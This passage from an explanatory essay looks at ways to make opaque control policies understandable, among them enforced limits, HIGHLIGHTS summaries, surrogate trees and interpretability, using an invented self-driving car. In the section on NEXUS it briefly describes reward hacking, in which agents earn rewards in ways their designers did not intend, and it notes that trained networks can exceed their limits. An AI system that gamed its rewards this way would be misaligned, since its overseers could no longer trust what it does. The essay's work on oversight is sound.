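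The invented car leaves no time for that. Its engineers have to make the difficult choices in advance, and an average rate of harm can hide those choices. Two networks might each cause harm in 1 per cent of engagements, one by hitting lorries and the other by swerving into motorcyclists. Véliz and colleagues worry similarly that treatment recommendations may contain hidden judgements about pain or length of life. The manufacturer could reveal the difference between the two networks by reporting who was harmed, again without explaining the computation.

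### A stated goal for each skill

People who want more than test results could ask what each skill is for, without demanding the full computation. In NEXUS, the game-playing agent, they can find this out by reading the rewards.

Emunds and colleagues found that ordinary agents in the submarine game mostly learned to shoot enemies, while NEXUS learned its skills more evenly. In *Kangaroo*, NEXUS reliably learned to climb and collect fruit, while the ordinary agents concentrated on threats. The researchers conclude that NEXUS is less prone to reward hacking, which means earning rewards in ways the designers didn't intend.

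But NEXUS learned most, not all, of the intended skills, and a skill keeps its label even if the network has learned it badly. A stated goal describes what the network was trained to do, so it needs a test of how well the network achieves it.

### Limits on the response

When people can already read what triggers the system, a response limit also lets them know the most it can do in the worst case. The limit can protect people even when the trigger is wrong, as the repair of the 737 MAX was meant to do. Engineers can limit the size of each action, the number of repetitions, the total effect or the time the policy stays in control. They can also require a pause before the system acts, as Koopman recommended for robotaxis after a collision.

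The evidence is stronger for enforced limits than for the other additions. For example, in the simulation with 15 aircraft, a check on each plan prevented the collision that the networks alone caused.

A limit can mislead people if it covers the wrong quantity. The original MCAS limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total, so repeated movements added up. Separate software has to enforce the limit, because a network trained to stay within it might still exceed it in an unfamiliar situation. That software also needs accurate inputs. A car can't reliably stay in its lane if it misidentifies a crack in the road as a lane marking.

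### Summaries of important situations

Nobody can watch a policy in every possible state. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) describes research on summaries that show people how an agent behaves in selected situations. A typical summary contains a fixed number of short clips.

HIGHLIGHTS, a method for choosing the clips, selects states in which the agent's choice has a large effect. One measure of this effect is the difference between the rewards the agent expects from its best and worst actions. On an empty road, these might be 98 and 95, a gap of 3. Just behind a stationary lorry, they might be 90 and 0, a gap of 90, so the software would show the clip with the lorry.

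Amir and Amir (2018) found in an experiment, reported in *HIGHLIGHTS*, that people judged agents' abilities better with these summaries than with simpler ones, and better still when the summaries included more varied states. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the clips with a breakdown of the expected reward, which could show, for example, how much of it came from avoiding a crash and how much from a smooth ride.

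Viewers still have to guess what the agent does in situations the clips don't show. According to *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), they might infer the agent's goal and predict what would serve it, or they might assume it will act as it did in similar situations. Two people could therefore make different predictions from the same clips.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that agents of very different ability can look alike in summaries because they act similarly in the most important states. Summaries can also leave out the worst cases. If the software selects states using the network's own estimates of reward, and those estimates miss a danger, the software won't rate the dangerous state as important and viewers may never see it.

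### Trees that imitate the network

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque one. Saulières lists 34 works that build surrogates for policies, half of which use decision trees. A tree could suggest why the invented car brakes in one situation and steers in another, but the trigger for intervening can't.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that researchers often confuse replacing a network with understanding it. A tree meant to replace the network should perform well, but one meant to help researchers understand it should also copy its mistakes, and a tree that performs better may hide the network's weaknesses. By this standard, the power-grid tree that completed more tests than its network is a good replacement but a questionable guide to how that network acts.

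Close agreement can also mislead. In an earlier study by Bewley and colleagues, the largest trees matched car-driving policies in more than 99.9 per cent of new cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Small differences can lead a car into situations the original policy would never have reached. If the invented car receives 20 commands a second, a three-second engagement contains 60 commands. With 99.9 per cent agreement and independent errors, the tree would differ from the network at least once in about 6 per cent of engagements. Bewley also questions studies that prove a tree is safe and then treat the proof as if it covered the network.

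Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) offer a way around this problem in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*. Their software simulates many possible futures from the current situation and groups them into a tree of likely actions, with a probability for each branch. The system can then restrict the network to the actions in the tree, so that the explanation also limits what the network can do.

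Mern and colleagues report that the restricted policy still performed well on a simple grid task, and they also tried the method on vaccine planning and cybersecurity. The method's weakness is that the simulation may miss something. If no simulated future includes a child running into the road, the tree may not contain the action that would avoid hitting the child.

### Looking inside the network

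Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the parts of a network combine to produce its outputs. Their work could describe the computation that a readable trigger leaves out, and it might reveal a fault before the conditions that expose it arise. Shakhovska and colleagues tested a less extreme version of their example, in which the hidden input varied slightly during testing. One standard measure of the predictions differed by less than 0.005 between the two models, while a measure of their internal sensitivities differed by about 0.4. But to use the sensitivity measure, somebody has to know what a sound network's sensitivities should look like.

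Partial analyses are easy to overinterpret. Rudin shows two maps of the parts of a photo that influenced a network. One is supposed to explain why the photo might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they look almost the same. The maps don't show how the network used those parts. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) sets out formal criteria for robust explanations of neural networks and cites studies in which explanations fail them. It leaves open how strongly meeting the criteria would indicate that an explanation is right.

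### Three versions of the same car

Suppose the invented car is travelling at 90 km/h towards a stationary lorry, with a motorcyclist in the next lane. All three versions use the same network and differ only in what the manufacturer adds to the trigger.

| What the manufacturer provides | Question the addition answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The 1.5-second trigger | When will the network take over? | Whether it will brake, swerve or do neither |
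| The trigger and a limit that keeps the car in its lane | How far sideways can it go? | How hard it will brake |
| The trigger, the limit and a summary of ten important situations | What does it tend to do when its choice matters most? | What it does in other situations, and why |

If the motorcyclist were told only what triggers the network, they could know that it will engage 37.5 metres from the lorry, but not whether the car will swerve into the next lane.

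If the limit works, it removes that danger. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide can move 0.85 metres to either side. To pass a lorry 2.5 metres wide in the middle of the lane, it would have to move 2.15 metres, so it hits the lorry at 36 km/h even with full braking. The limit protects the motorcyclist, but if the next lane is empty, it harms the people in the car, who might otherwise have escaped. A better limit might let the car leave its lane when separate sensors show that the next one is clear.

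Suppose the summary shows the network braking fully in eight of the ten situations. In the other two, a van is close behind, and the network brakes at only half strength. At 90 km/h, that would raise the speed of the collision with the lorry from 36 to about 69 km/h. A regulator who knew only the trigger and the limit would not know that the network makes a crash in front worse to reduce the risk of one behind. A regulator who saw those clips could ask the manufacturer either to justify the choice or to rule it out by setting a minimum braking force.
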